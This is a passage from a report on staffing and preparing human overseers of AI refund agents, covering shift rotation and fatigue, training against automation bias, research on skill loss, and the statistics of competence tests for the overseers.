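| 08:00 | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
| 08:30 | Overseer C | Overseer A | Overseer B |
| 09:00 | Overseer B | Overseer C | Overseer A |

The pattern then repeats, so each person works for an hour on two different tasks and then leaves the screen for half an hour. Some of those half hours are for rest and meals. In others, the overseer can phone customers or write up a faulty refund without holding up the queue.

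Nobody reviews refunds at night. If five risky refunds an hour arrive between 23:00 and 07:00, 40 are waiting in the morning. Two overseers review these while the third watches the routine refunds. Together, the two can check 80 an hour while 30 more arrive each hour, so they clear the backlog in 48 minutes and then start the rotation.

The agents may continue to pay small routine refunds overnight, up to a fixed total. If the agents reach that limit, the software stops all payments and calls an overseer at home. The overseer only confirms that the payments have stopped and leaves the diagnosis and restart to the morning shift, because people think poorly just after waking. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, participants who received no countermeasure had more lapses on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) 5 and 20 minutes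 after waking than at 55 minutes. An overseer who is called during the night does not work the next early shift.

Overseers who move from late to early shifts get a day off in between. Otherwise they would finish at 23:00 and start again at 07:00, with eight hours to travel, eat and sleep.

| Choice | Support from evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour turns | Detection often falls within half an hour, and breaks can restore it | Whether changing to another screen task helps as much as a rest |
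| Eight-hour shifts | Longer waking days mean more lapses; studies link 12-hour days to more injuries | That eight hours is the right length for this job |
| No reviews at night | Night work combines sleep pressure with the low point of the body clock | That customers can wait until morning |
| No diagnosis or restart by a person just woken | Laboratory tests of sleep inertia | The cap on overnight payments |
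| A day off between late and early shifts | Short sleep impairs people, and several normal nights may not restore them | One day instead of two |
| Self-declaration without loss of pay | People sometimes notice severe fatigue | That overseers will trust the promise |

The evidence for shorter shifts is weaker than it looks. *Fighting fatigue and maintaining 10 CFR Part 26 compliance* (Pieper and Scholz, 2024) cites research that associates 12-hour days with a 37% higher risk of injury. But injury rates don't measure oversight errors such as missed refunds, and people who work 12-hour days often have more dangerous jobs, which may explain some of the higher risk. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, during which overseers can lose track of an open case.

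Some deployers, such as hospitals, cannot leave decisions until morning. They could use overseers in a time zone where it is daytime. If that is impossible, they need at least two people awake, with frequent breaks, few nights in a row and as little difficult work as possible in the hours before dawn.

The refund roster requires 336 hours of work a week, which would take nine full-time people, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. A retailer that can afford only two overseers per shift would need 224 hours a week, or six full-time people. The two could still swap tasks every half hour, and the software could hold all refunds for ten minutes every hour while both take a break.

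## Training for each role and preventing loss of skill

Even a rested overseer with a manageable queue has to know how the agents fail and how to respond. Training can teach this, but the skill may fade with long reliance on the agents. A deployer therefore has to plan both initial training and follow-up practice.

### Deriving the training from the task analysis

The deployer decides how well a person must perform each step in the task analysis and measures how well its staff perform it now. It then designs exercises to close the gap, tests whether they worked and revises them when the job changes. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this a systems approach to training and may accept a refresher programme built this way in place of a prescribed list of lectures, exercises and evaluations.

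In the example of the duplicate refund for the coat, the task analysis allows the overseer 40 seconds to compare the request with the order, delivery and payment records. The retailer decides that overseers working at normal speed must catch at least 80% of duplicates and wrongly block at most 5% of valid refunds. New staff try a set of practice refunds and catch only half of the duplicates.

Before designing an exercise, the retailer has to find out why staff miss the agents' errors. If the payment history loads too slowly, staff need a faster screen rather than training. If they open the history but don't realise that one purchase can appear under two order numbers, they need practice with such cases. The retailer then tests them on refunds they have not seen before. If a later update leads the agents to split one refund into two smaller payments, the retailer adds that error to the exercises.

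The refund operation has four roles. Approvers are the overseers who review refunds, and a shift supervisor runs their team. A technical responder can halt and repair the agents, and an executive has the authority to stop the whole refund service. The standards in this table are invented.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | Exercise | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Find the record that contradicts a proposal, block the payment and confirm the result in the ledger | 60 practice refunds, 12 of them faulty | 80% of faults caught, at most 5% false alarms, 90 seconds each |
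| Shift supervisor | Recognise a pattern across cases, move staff, hold the queue and call for help | A replay of an afternoon when a faulty update floods the queue | Holds the queue within ten minutes of the third matching fault |
| Technical responder | Stop the agents, prove from the ledger that payments have stopped, and restore an earlier version | A fault in a copy of the system, with the usual stop control out of order | Payments stop within five minutes |
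| Executive | Decide whether to stop the service on incomplete information, and set conditions for restarting it | A telephone briefing with two conflicting reports | A clear decision within ten minutes |

The second column lists actions because people can know a rule without being able to apply it. An approver may know the refund policy by heart but never have opened the form for blocking a payment. A general course on AI literacy, which the law may also require, does not replace these exercises.

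Training also cannot fix a badly designed role. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from the outputs they approve. A supervisor whose bonus depends on a short queue has a reason not to pause it, even if the drill went well.

### Warnings compared with experience of failure

The easiest way to counter automation bias is to tell overseers about it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning alone with a warning plus direct experience of failures. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it then missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

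The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. When the aid first missed one, 80% of the students who had received only the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced misses. By the aid's next miss, the difference had almost disappeared (22% compared with 18%), so experiencing one miss had apparently prepared the first group better than the warning had.

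For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and the two groups did equally badly. Experiencing missed faults had made students check the system more often when no alarm was showing, but it had not made them check diagnoses more thoroughly. In a 2006 experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found that people who were given wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed faults.

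Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every main function. The refund agents can fail in two corresponding ways. They can pay a bad refund as routine without alerting anyone, or they can send it for review with a recommendation to approve. An approver who has practised only on recommendations may be no better at watching the routine payments.

The experiment had only 23 usable participants, all of them students, and tested them on the day of their training. Faults were also far more common than in most oversight jobs. The results are a good reason to include failures in training, but they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

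Newer experiments suggest that task expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and lay participants used AI suggestions to make tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on these questions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, cites a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but the drop was still large.

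Neither experiment tested a training method, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends letting people experience the system's actual errors. It also cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A deployer can use a deliberately flawed agent in exercises, where it does no harm, and leave the live system alone, as Bainbridge advised.

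### Practice, feedback and independent checks

Daily work gives overseers too little practice with faults. Under the new roster, each overseer reviews about 87 risky refunds a shift, and finds a faulty one only about every six shifts and a duplicate about every 58 shifts, which is nearly three months of full-time work. A practice set of 60 refunds, 12 of them faulty, takes 90 minutes and contains as many faults as 69 shifts of daily work.

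The set should use faults that these agents actually make. It also needs sound refunds that look odd, or approvers will learn to block anything unusual. After each decision, including misses and false alarms, the approver should see the record that settled the case. When one case in five has a fault, people will object more readily than they would in live work, so the last sets should contain very few faults. Approvers should do well on these last sets before they work on the real queue.

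Approvers also need to know when to form their own opinion before reading the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. The approver records a decision first, which prevents the agent's recommendation from becoming the starting point. This takes longer, so the retailer might require it for refunds above €300, for a second refund to the same customer within a month, and for a random one in 20 of the rest. The random sample is included because some of the agents' errors will not fit any rule. The agent's stated confidence is a weak guide to where the errors are, as the medical audits with Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 showed.

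### What training cannot change

Training can change what people know, where they look and how much evidence they want before they object, but it does not increase their capacity for attention. In the spacecraft experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to disprove it, so telling them to check would not have helped.

Still, experience of failures greatly reduced misses in the same experiment, so *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* may be too pessimistic in concluding that training does not prevent automation bias.

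Mitchell and colleagues also propose teaching overseers to notice when their attention is flagging. They did not test this, and research on sleep loss gives reason to doubt that it would work, because tired people judge their own condition poorly. If approvers miss more faults in the last ten minutes of each half-hour turn, shortening the turns is a better remedy than more training.

### What pilots forget

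Skills fade without use, as Bainbridge argued, but research on pilots suggests that some fade much faster than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

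Airline pilots work regularly, but automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours in a simulator and took away one automatic system after another. The pilots were somewhat rusty but still flew well by hand, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

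The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to use the older radio equipment, and all but one could still tune it, but many had lost the habit of working out where they were and what came next. Only one pilot made no errors. Four did not set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing.

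The researchers also disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and then made instruments fail. When an altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An approver could similarly notice that a refund looks odd but approve it without opening the payment history.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep these skills as long as they pay attention to what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but weaker navigators may also be more easily distracted, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right. Nobody had tested the pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill each had lost.

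Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular refresher training handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect this is because the training repeats a few familiar failures. A retailer that uses the same 60 practice refunds every year could likewise find that the practice doesn't improve performance.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

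The best-known study of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopies at four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

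The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The two clinics with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually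 high results to be followed by results closer to the average. The doctors also knew whether the AI was on.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Haste or a different mix of patients would lower detection with or without AI, so this result is a further reason for caution. But the figures also fit a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

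If AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Such a change might reverse quickly.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

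| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that interval. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss.

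The results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after people stop using AI. This is of little help to a deployer, because its overseers use the system every day and may have to work without it at any moment.

Other studies are more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in detection without AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI had better results later, but they studied only six people. *Augmentation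 or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

### Programmers and other learners

An approver who joins after the agents arrive may never acquire the skills that existing experts risk losing. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* is named for this problem and distinguishes it from deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse.

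In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with a code library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that an overseer needs most. The assisted group was also not significantly faster at the tasks. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how.

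Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. Each group had only two to seven members, and participants chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o and expect agents to harm learning more because they require less thought from the user.

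Similarly, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 55 programming students and found that 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 48% of those who had used it.

AI can also improve learning if the person does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two large trials. In one, about a thousand school students practised mathematics. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. In the other, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI commented on their attempts, and most measures of their skill rose by about one standard deviation. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that dental students who used ChatGPT alongside training videos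 scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test than students who had only the videos. For the retailer, these results favour an AI that sets practice refunds and criticises the approver's decisions over one that explains the right answer in advance.

All these trials cover hours or weeks, and there is little long-term evidence on working programmers. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote and deleted much more code. But the logs record habits, so they can't show what the developers could still do unaided.

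### Scheduled practice without AI

People can perform well with AI while their own skill fades. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's performance with AI systematically overestimated their later performance without it. A deployer that wants its overseers to keep a skill therefore has to schedule work that uses it.

In an unaided session, the refund overseer sees the request and the original records but not the agent's proposal. After the overseer decides, the software reveals the proposal. If the two disagree, it holds the payment until a colleague settles the disagreement. The only effect on the customer is a short delay. If nine overseers each spend an hour a week on this, the sessions take 9 of the 336 rostered hours, or less than 3%. The retailer could also make one review turn a day in the rotation unaided. New approvers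 should start with unaided sessions, before they can rely on an agent's answer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work and rotation between aided and unaided tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest practicing the mental skills more often, on a computer simulator if necessary. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The pilots of 1971 had lost a good deal of skill after four months, so a gap that long is probably too long.

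Nuclear regulation sets a minimum for recent practice. A licensed operator at a power reactor must actively work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. An operator who falls below this minimum must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified operator's direction before returning, including a complete tour of the plant and all required shift-handover procedures. The plant must also certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

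Ordinary shifts give nuclear plant operators little practice with rare events, so the standard refresher programme lists those events separately and includes periodic tests. Operators practise some tasks every year, such as controlling the feedwater by hand during startup and shutdown. They practise others every two years, such as responding to a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They may use a simulator for tasks they do not perform at the plant.

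The retailer needs both kinds of rule. In seven 8-hour shifts, an approver reviews about 607 risky refunds. If one in 500 is faulty, the approver has a 30% chance of seeing no faulty refunds and an 89% chance of seeing no duplicates. A sensible minimum might be seven shifts a quarter, an unaided session every week and a fresh practice set every quarter. An approver who falls short would work 40 hours beside a qualified colleague and learn how the agents have changed. These figures come from reactor operation and would need testing. The technical responder and the executive may go years without a real emergency, so they depend almost entirely on drills.

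### When the AI is better at the task

Practice keeps people able to judge refunds, but the agents may judge them better than any person, and human corrections can then make the results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better at the task (a standardised difference of 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Most of the systems were older classifiers, and results varied widely. In a later experiment, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

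In 10,000 risky refunds, an overseer who catches 80% of faults and wrongly blocks 5% of sound refunds prevents 16 bad payments but adds 499 needless blocks. Removing the overseer would therefore improve accuracy, but a needless block may only delay a refund, while a bad payment loses money. Before counting wages, the overseer is worthwhile if the loss from a bad payment is more than about 31 times the loss from a needless block.

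In such a job, training should focus on checking the agent's work. Approvers learn to block a refund only if they can name a record that contradicts it or a fact the agent did not have, such as a phone call from the customer that morning. If they have only a vague suspicion, they open another record or ask a colleague. Approvers should also learn where the agent is weak, since an agent that is better on average can still be worse on some kinds of refund.

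The retailer can find these weak spots by comparing the agents' proposals with the final decisions for each kind of refund, once it knows which were right. Where overrides mostly make decisions worse, it could stop asking for approval and rely on fixed payment limits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* similarly advises organisations to assign people to exceptions and other work where they add something, and to automate the rest openly.

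Some people must still be able to stop the agents. A technical responder can see from the ledger that the same payment has gone out a thousand times, even if they are no better than the agents at judging refunds. The retailer also has to decide what happens when the agents are unavailable. If it has let its staff lose their skill at judging refunds, it can't count on them to process the queue by hand, and customers will have to wait.

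## Testing whether an individual overseer is competent

An approver who has finished the exercises and keeps up the weekly practice may still catch too few faults at working speed. A deployer can test this by giving the approver cases whose faults the deployer already knows and counting how many the approver catches. Course certificates, quiz scores, years of experience and the approver's own confidence are easier to collect, but they are weak evidence of performance.

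### Why certificates, experience and confidence are weak evidence

Inspectors who look for hidden cracks in pipes and pressure vessels have a job much like an overseer's, because they seldom meet a real flaw. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), from the US power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reviewed practical tests of such inspectors. The candidates were experienced and already certified, but the pass rate at the first attempt rarely exceeded 50%. In repeat tests for one kind of pipe crack, the pass rate averaged 57%.

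EPRI also found no positive relationship between years of experience and test performance among 32 candidates, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. EPRI's explanation is that people learn when their results are measured and they hear about them, and ordinary work provides little of either when real flaws are rare. The same applies to overseers. A refund approver, for example, may never hear about the faulty refunds they approved.

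People with the same job can also perform very differently. In a NASA-sponsored study from the early 1970s, three inspectors used the same dye method on the same aluminium plates, which contained 311 cracks. They found 173, 187 and 233 of them (56%, 60% and 75%). The study did not report false alarms, so the third inspector may have been more willing to report cracks rather than better at finding them.

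Some of the tests were very strict, so the low pass rates do not prove that most inspectors were poor. For reactor vessels, most candidates had to find every one of 7 to 10 flaws. An inspector who finds 95% of flaws would miss at least one of ten, and so fail, 40% of the time.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that their programmers' confidence was no substitute for a test, and that frequent use of AI agents did not predict success. The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Each programmer tended to give higher ratings on tasks where they caught the defect than on tasks where they missed it. But programmers who generally gave high ratings were not more thorough than those who gave low ones, so a supervisor could not use the ratings to compare two approvers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants with a redesigned review screen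 found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

A written test can check whether an approver knows the refund limits and when to call a supervisor, and it can cover situations that are hard to simulate. But it cannot show whether the approver will open the payment history when 20 refunds are waiting.

### Building a test for the refund approvers

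The retailer's existing standard requires approvers to catch at least 80% of faults, wrongly block at most 5% of sound refunds, and spend 90 seconds on each refund. These figures are invented. To test whether an approver meets the standard, the retailer first lists the kinds of fault its agents make, how often each occurs, and how much harm it does. It then chooses how many of each kind to include in the test.

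| Kind of fault | Share of real faults | Harm | Number in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 50% | Low | 15 |
| Item returned too late | 30% | Low | 15 |
| Duplicate refund | 10% | Medium | 15 |
| Payment to a stranger's account | 10% | High | 15 |

If the test copied the real shares, it would contain only six payments to strangers' accounts, too few to reveal a weakness in the costliest kind of fault. Using equal numbers of each kind solves this, but the total score then no longer reflects the real mix of faults. Suppose an approver sees 15 of each kind and catches all 15 wrong amounts, 14 late returns, 14 duplicates and 11 payments to strangers. The approver's score is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Weighted by the real shares, it is about 95%, because the approver does best on the most common faults. Neither figure shows that the approver missed 4 of the 15 most harmful faults, so the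 retailer also needs a separate limit on misses of that kind.

The retailer can take faults from its records or create them by altering correct refunds. It should try them out first, because their difficulty is hard to predict. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers resolved 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The pilot had not revealed this gap. A trial with experienced approvers and untrained newcomers would show which faults nobody can catch and which everybody catches. If the newcomers do as well as the approvers, the test does not measure the skill the job requires.

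Next, the retailer mixes the 60 faults with 540 sound refunds, including some that look odd. This makes one refund in ten faulty, far above the real rate of one in 500, but it keeps the test to 600 refunds. Approvers use their normal screen and records and work in their normal half-hour turns. The refunds arrive at 30 an hour, so the test takes 20 hours, about as much reviewing as an approver does in seven shifts. Testing nine approvers once a year would take 180 hours, or about 1% of the rostered time.

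The retailer scores three things for each fault:

- detection: whether the approver objected to the refund;
- diagnosis: whether the approver can name the record that contradicts it;
- action: whether the approver blocked the payment and confirmed the result in the ledger.

A fault counts as caught only if the approver detected it and acted on it. The separate scores show what to fix. An approver who objects to 57 faults but completes the blocking form for only 50 needs practice with the form. One who blocks 57 but can explain only 40 may be reacting to superficial oddities, and could do worse when the agents' errors look more ordinary. The retailer should ask for explanations after each session, so that the extra work does not discourage objections.

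The retailer has to set the pass mark before anyone takes the test. Otherwise a manager who is short of staff may decide afterwards that 70% is good enough. Nuclear regulation takes a similar precaution. Under eCFR's *Implementation*, the NRC must prepare examinations for new operators using the criteria that were in effect six months before the examination date.

### How many faults a test needs

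An approver who catches 90% of faults has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. That chance first falls below 5% at 29 faults (0.9²⁹ = 4.7%), and it is smaller for an approver with a lower catch rate. Catching all the faults in a 29-fault test therefore shows a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 faults without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%).

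NASA uses the 29-fault test for inspectors of spacecraft parts in which a crack could be catastrophic. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as one of two approved ways to show 90% detection with 95% confidence. All 29 flaws have the same target size, which limits what the test shows. Similarly, testing a refund approver with 29 duplicates would show only that the approver can catch duplicates.

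Waiting for real faults is impractical because they are rare and the retailer wouldn't know about all the ones an approver missed. Simulated cases solve both problems. At one fault in 500 refunds, an approver would have to review 14,500 refunds to see 29 faults. At 30 refunds an hour, that would take about 483 hours, or roughly 40 of the old 12-hour shifts. Under the new roster, in which each approver reviews about 87 risky refunds a shift, it would take 167 shifts, or about eight months.

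The 29-fault test often fails good approvers. Someone who catches 95% of faults, above the required 90%, passes only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). A larger test can allow some misses and still give the same protection against weak approvers.

| Faults in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 90% | With 95% | With 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
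| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 103 | 5 | 4.8% | 59% | 98% |
| 167 | 10 | 4.8% | 78% | Over 99% |

Even with 167 faults in the test, more than a fifth of approvers who catch 95% of faults would fail. The retailer can fail fewer of them by setting a lower standard. Its standard is 80%, and an approver who misses no more than 6 of 60 faults has shown, with 95% confidence, a true catch rate of at least 80%. Someone with a true rate of 80% would pass this test 3% of the time, compared with 61% for someone with a rate of 90% and 97% for someone with a rate of 95%. If the retailer also requires no more than one miss among the 15 payments to strangers' accounts, an approver who catches 95% of faults would pass 82% of the time.

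The practice set from the training programme is too small to test whether an individual approver is competent. It contains 12 faults, so an approver must catch at least 10 to meet the 80% standard. An approver whose true catch rate is only 70% would do that a quarter of the time.

The calculations assume that an approver's results on different faults are independent, and that the faults in the test are a fair sample of those at work. A tired approver who misses several in a row breaks the first assumption. Even with 95% confidence, fewer than 95% of those who pass may be competent, because that share also depends on how many competent candidates took the test. Suppose that only one candidate in ten catches 95% of faults and the others catch 85%. About a quarter of those who pass the 29-fault test will be from the weaker group.

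Allowing retakes also weakens a test. Someone with a true rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-fault test once, but a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The retailer should require more training before a retake and limit the number of attempts.

Testing everyone individually is expensive, and NASA avoids it for some standard inspection methods. It publishes a table of the largest flaw sizes that most qualified inspectors might miss, and engineers assume that an inspection will find anything larger. A deployer could similarly rely on group results for obvious faults. For faults that do serious harm, it isn't enough to know that most approvers would catch them, because one weak approver works alone on every third turn.

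### False alarms and inflated results

An approver who blocks every refund would catch all 29 faults in a test of 29, so Koshti and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms in every test and agreeing on a maximum rate beforehand. NASA's standard sets no maximum, but the guidebook uses 1% with 95% confidence. By simple counting, showing that an approver meets that limit would take 299 sound cases without a false alarm.

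The retailer's 5% limit on wrongly blocked refunds is easier to test. An approver may wrongly block up to 18 of the 540 sound refunds, or 3.3%. The allowance is below 5% because an approver whose true rate is slightly above the limit could score under it by luck. An approver has to meet both limits in the same test. Otherwise, someone could meet the limit for missed faults by objecting to everything, and meet the limit for blocked refunds on another day by objecting to nothing.

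The test also has a higher share of faults than the live queue, and people object more readily when faults are common. Suppose an approver catches 95% of the faults in the test and wrongly blocks 2% of the sound refunds, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.70. At work, where faults are 50 times rarer, the approver objects less readily and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of sound refunds. With the same sensitivity, the approver now catches only 73% of faults. The test measured the approver's ability correctly, but the retailer has approved someone who will fall short of its 80% standard in the live queue.

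A test result is therefore best read as what an approver can do when alert to faults. The retailer can bring the test closer to daily work by spreading the faults unevenly, so that some half-hour turns contain none, and by not saying how many there are. It can also set the pass mark higher than the detection rate it needs at work. To measure the difference between performance in the test and at work, the retailer would have to plant known faults in the live queue.

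In a nuclear-industry study described by EPRI, 12 qualified analysts examined data from 818 steam-generator tubes under test conditions, and two others examined the same tubes under field conditions. The average detection rate was only slightly lower in the field. But the tubes contained 1,363 reportable signs of corrosion, so flaws were common in both conditions. The study suggests that ordinary working conditions need not ruin performance, but it did not test how analysts perform when faults are rare.

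### Agreement between assessors, leaks and fairness

Software can score detection and most actions from the log, but a person has to judge whether an explanation is good enough. Two assessors should therefore score a sample independently. Simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose each accepts 90% of the explanations, and they agree on 90 out of 100. Two people who accepted 90% at random would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

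kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two assessors agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If they agree in 90% of cases and would agree in 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. When two members of Dissanayake's team independently classified how programmers had checked the agent's work, they agreed in 75% of cases, and kappa was 0.63 on a version that gives partial credit for near misses. If agreement is low, the assessors need clearer criteria, such as a list of the records that would count as a correct explanation for each fault.

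Leaks can make a test much easier to pass. Someone with a true catch rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-fault test. If a colleague has described 15 of the faults, only the other 14 still test that person's ability, and the chance rises to 23%. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a procedure for inspectors of nuclear plants, has several precautions a deployer could copy. Plants test their crews in different weeks, and each week's test should repeat less than half of the items already used in that round. Staff keep operators who have finished an item away from those who have not. An operator who wrote or tried out an item may not be tested on it.

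Rising scores can also be a sign that test items have leaked. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of answers to questions from plants, inspectors check whether average scores climb from one crew to the next when a plant has reused many items. The NRC also rejects reusing items in a retake, even those the operator answered correctly, because this would inflate the result.

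The tests need to be fair because they can affect people's livelihoods. EPRI notes that inspectors who fail may not get nuclear jobs. Designers of the reactor-vessel tests wanted no more than 5% of unqualified candidates to pass. A later calculation put the actual figure at about 1%, but by the same calculation at least 5% of the candidates who should have qualified failed. An approver who narrowly fails should get a longer test, or more practice and then a new test, before the retailer makes decisions about their career.

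Versions of the test also need to be equally difficult, with a similar mix of easy and hard duplicates, so that candidates' scores are comparable. The test should not depend on skills that the job does not need, such as fast typing. Nuclear operators have complained to the NRC about "trick questions" in its written examinations. The NRC answered that truly knowledgeable candidates should pass regardless of their test-taking skills, but that does not show whether a particular question is fair. A deployer can check a question by comparing results on it with results on the rest of the test. If the approvers who do best on the rest miss the question as often as those who do worst, it is probably misleading and should be removed.

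If most approvers fail, the cause may be slow records or a time limit that is too short. The NRC treats a failure rate above 20% as a deficiency in the plant's performance, as well as dealing with the individuals who failed.

### How nuclear operators requalify

US nuclear plants have the most developed system for retesting people who supervise automation. Section 55.59 of Title 10 (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) requires every licensed operator to complete a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, then promptly begin another. During each programme, operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The examinations must also identify topics on which operators need retraining, and supervisors or training staff observe operators' work between tests.

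According to the inspection procedure, each operator in a plant's operating test normally performs at least five short tasks, two in the simulator or control room and two elsewhere in the plant. In at least two of the five, the usual method does not work and the operator has to find another. Each task needs a time limit and a list of critical steps. A task with only one simple step is too easy, and one that takes more than 45 minutes is probably too hard.

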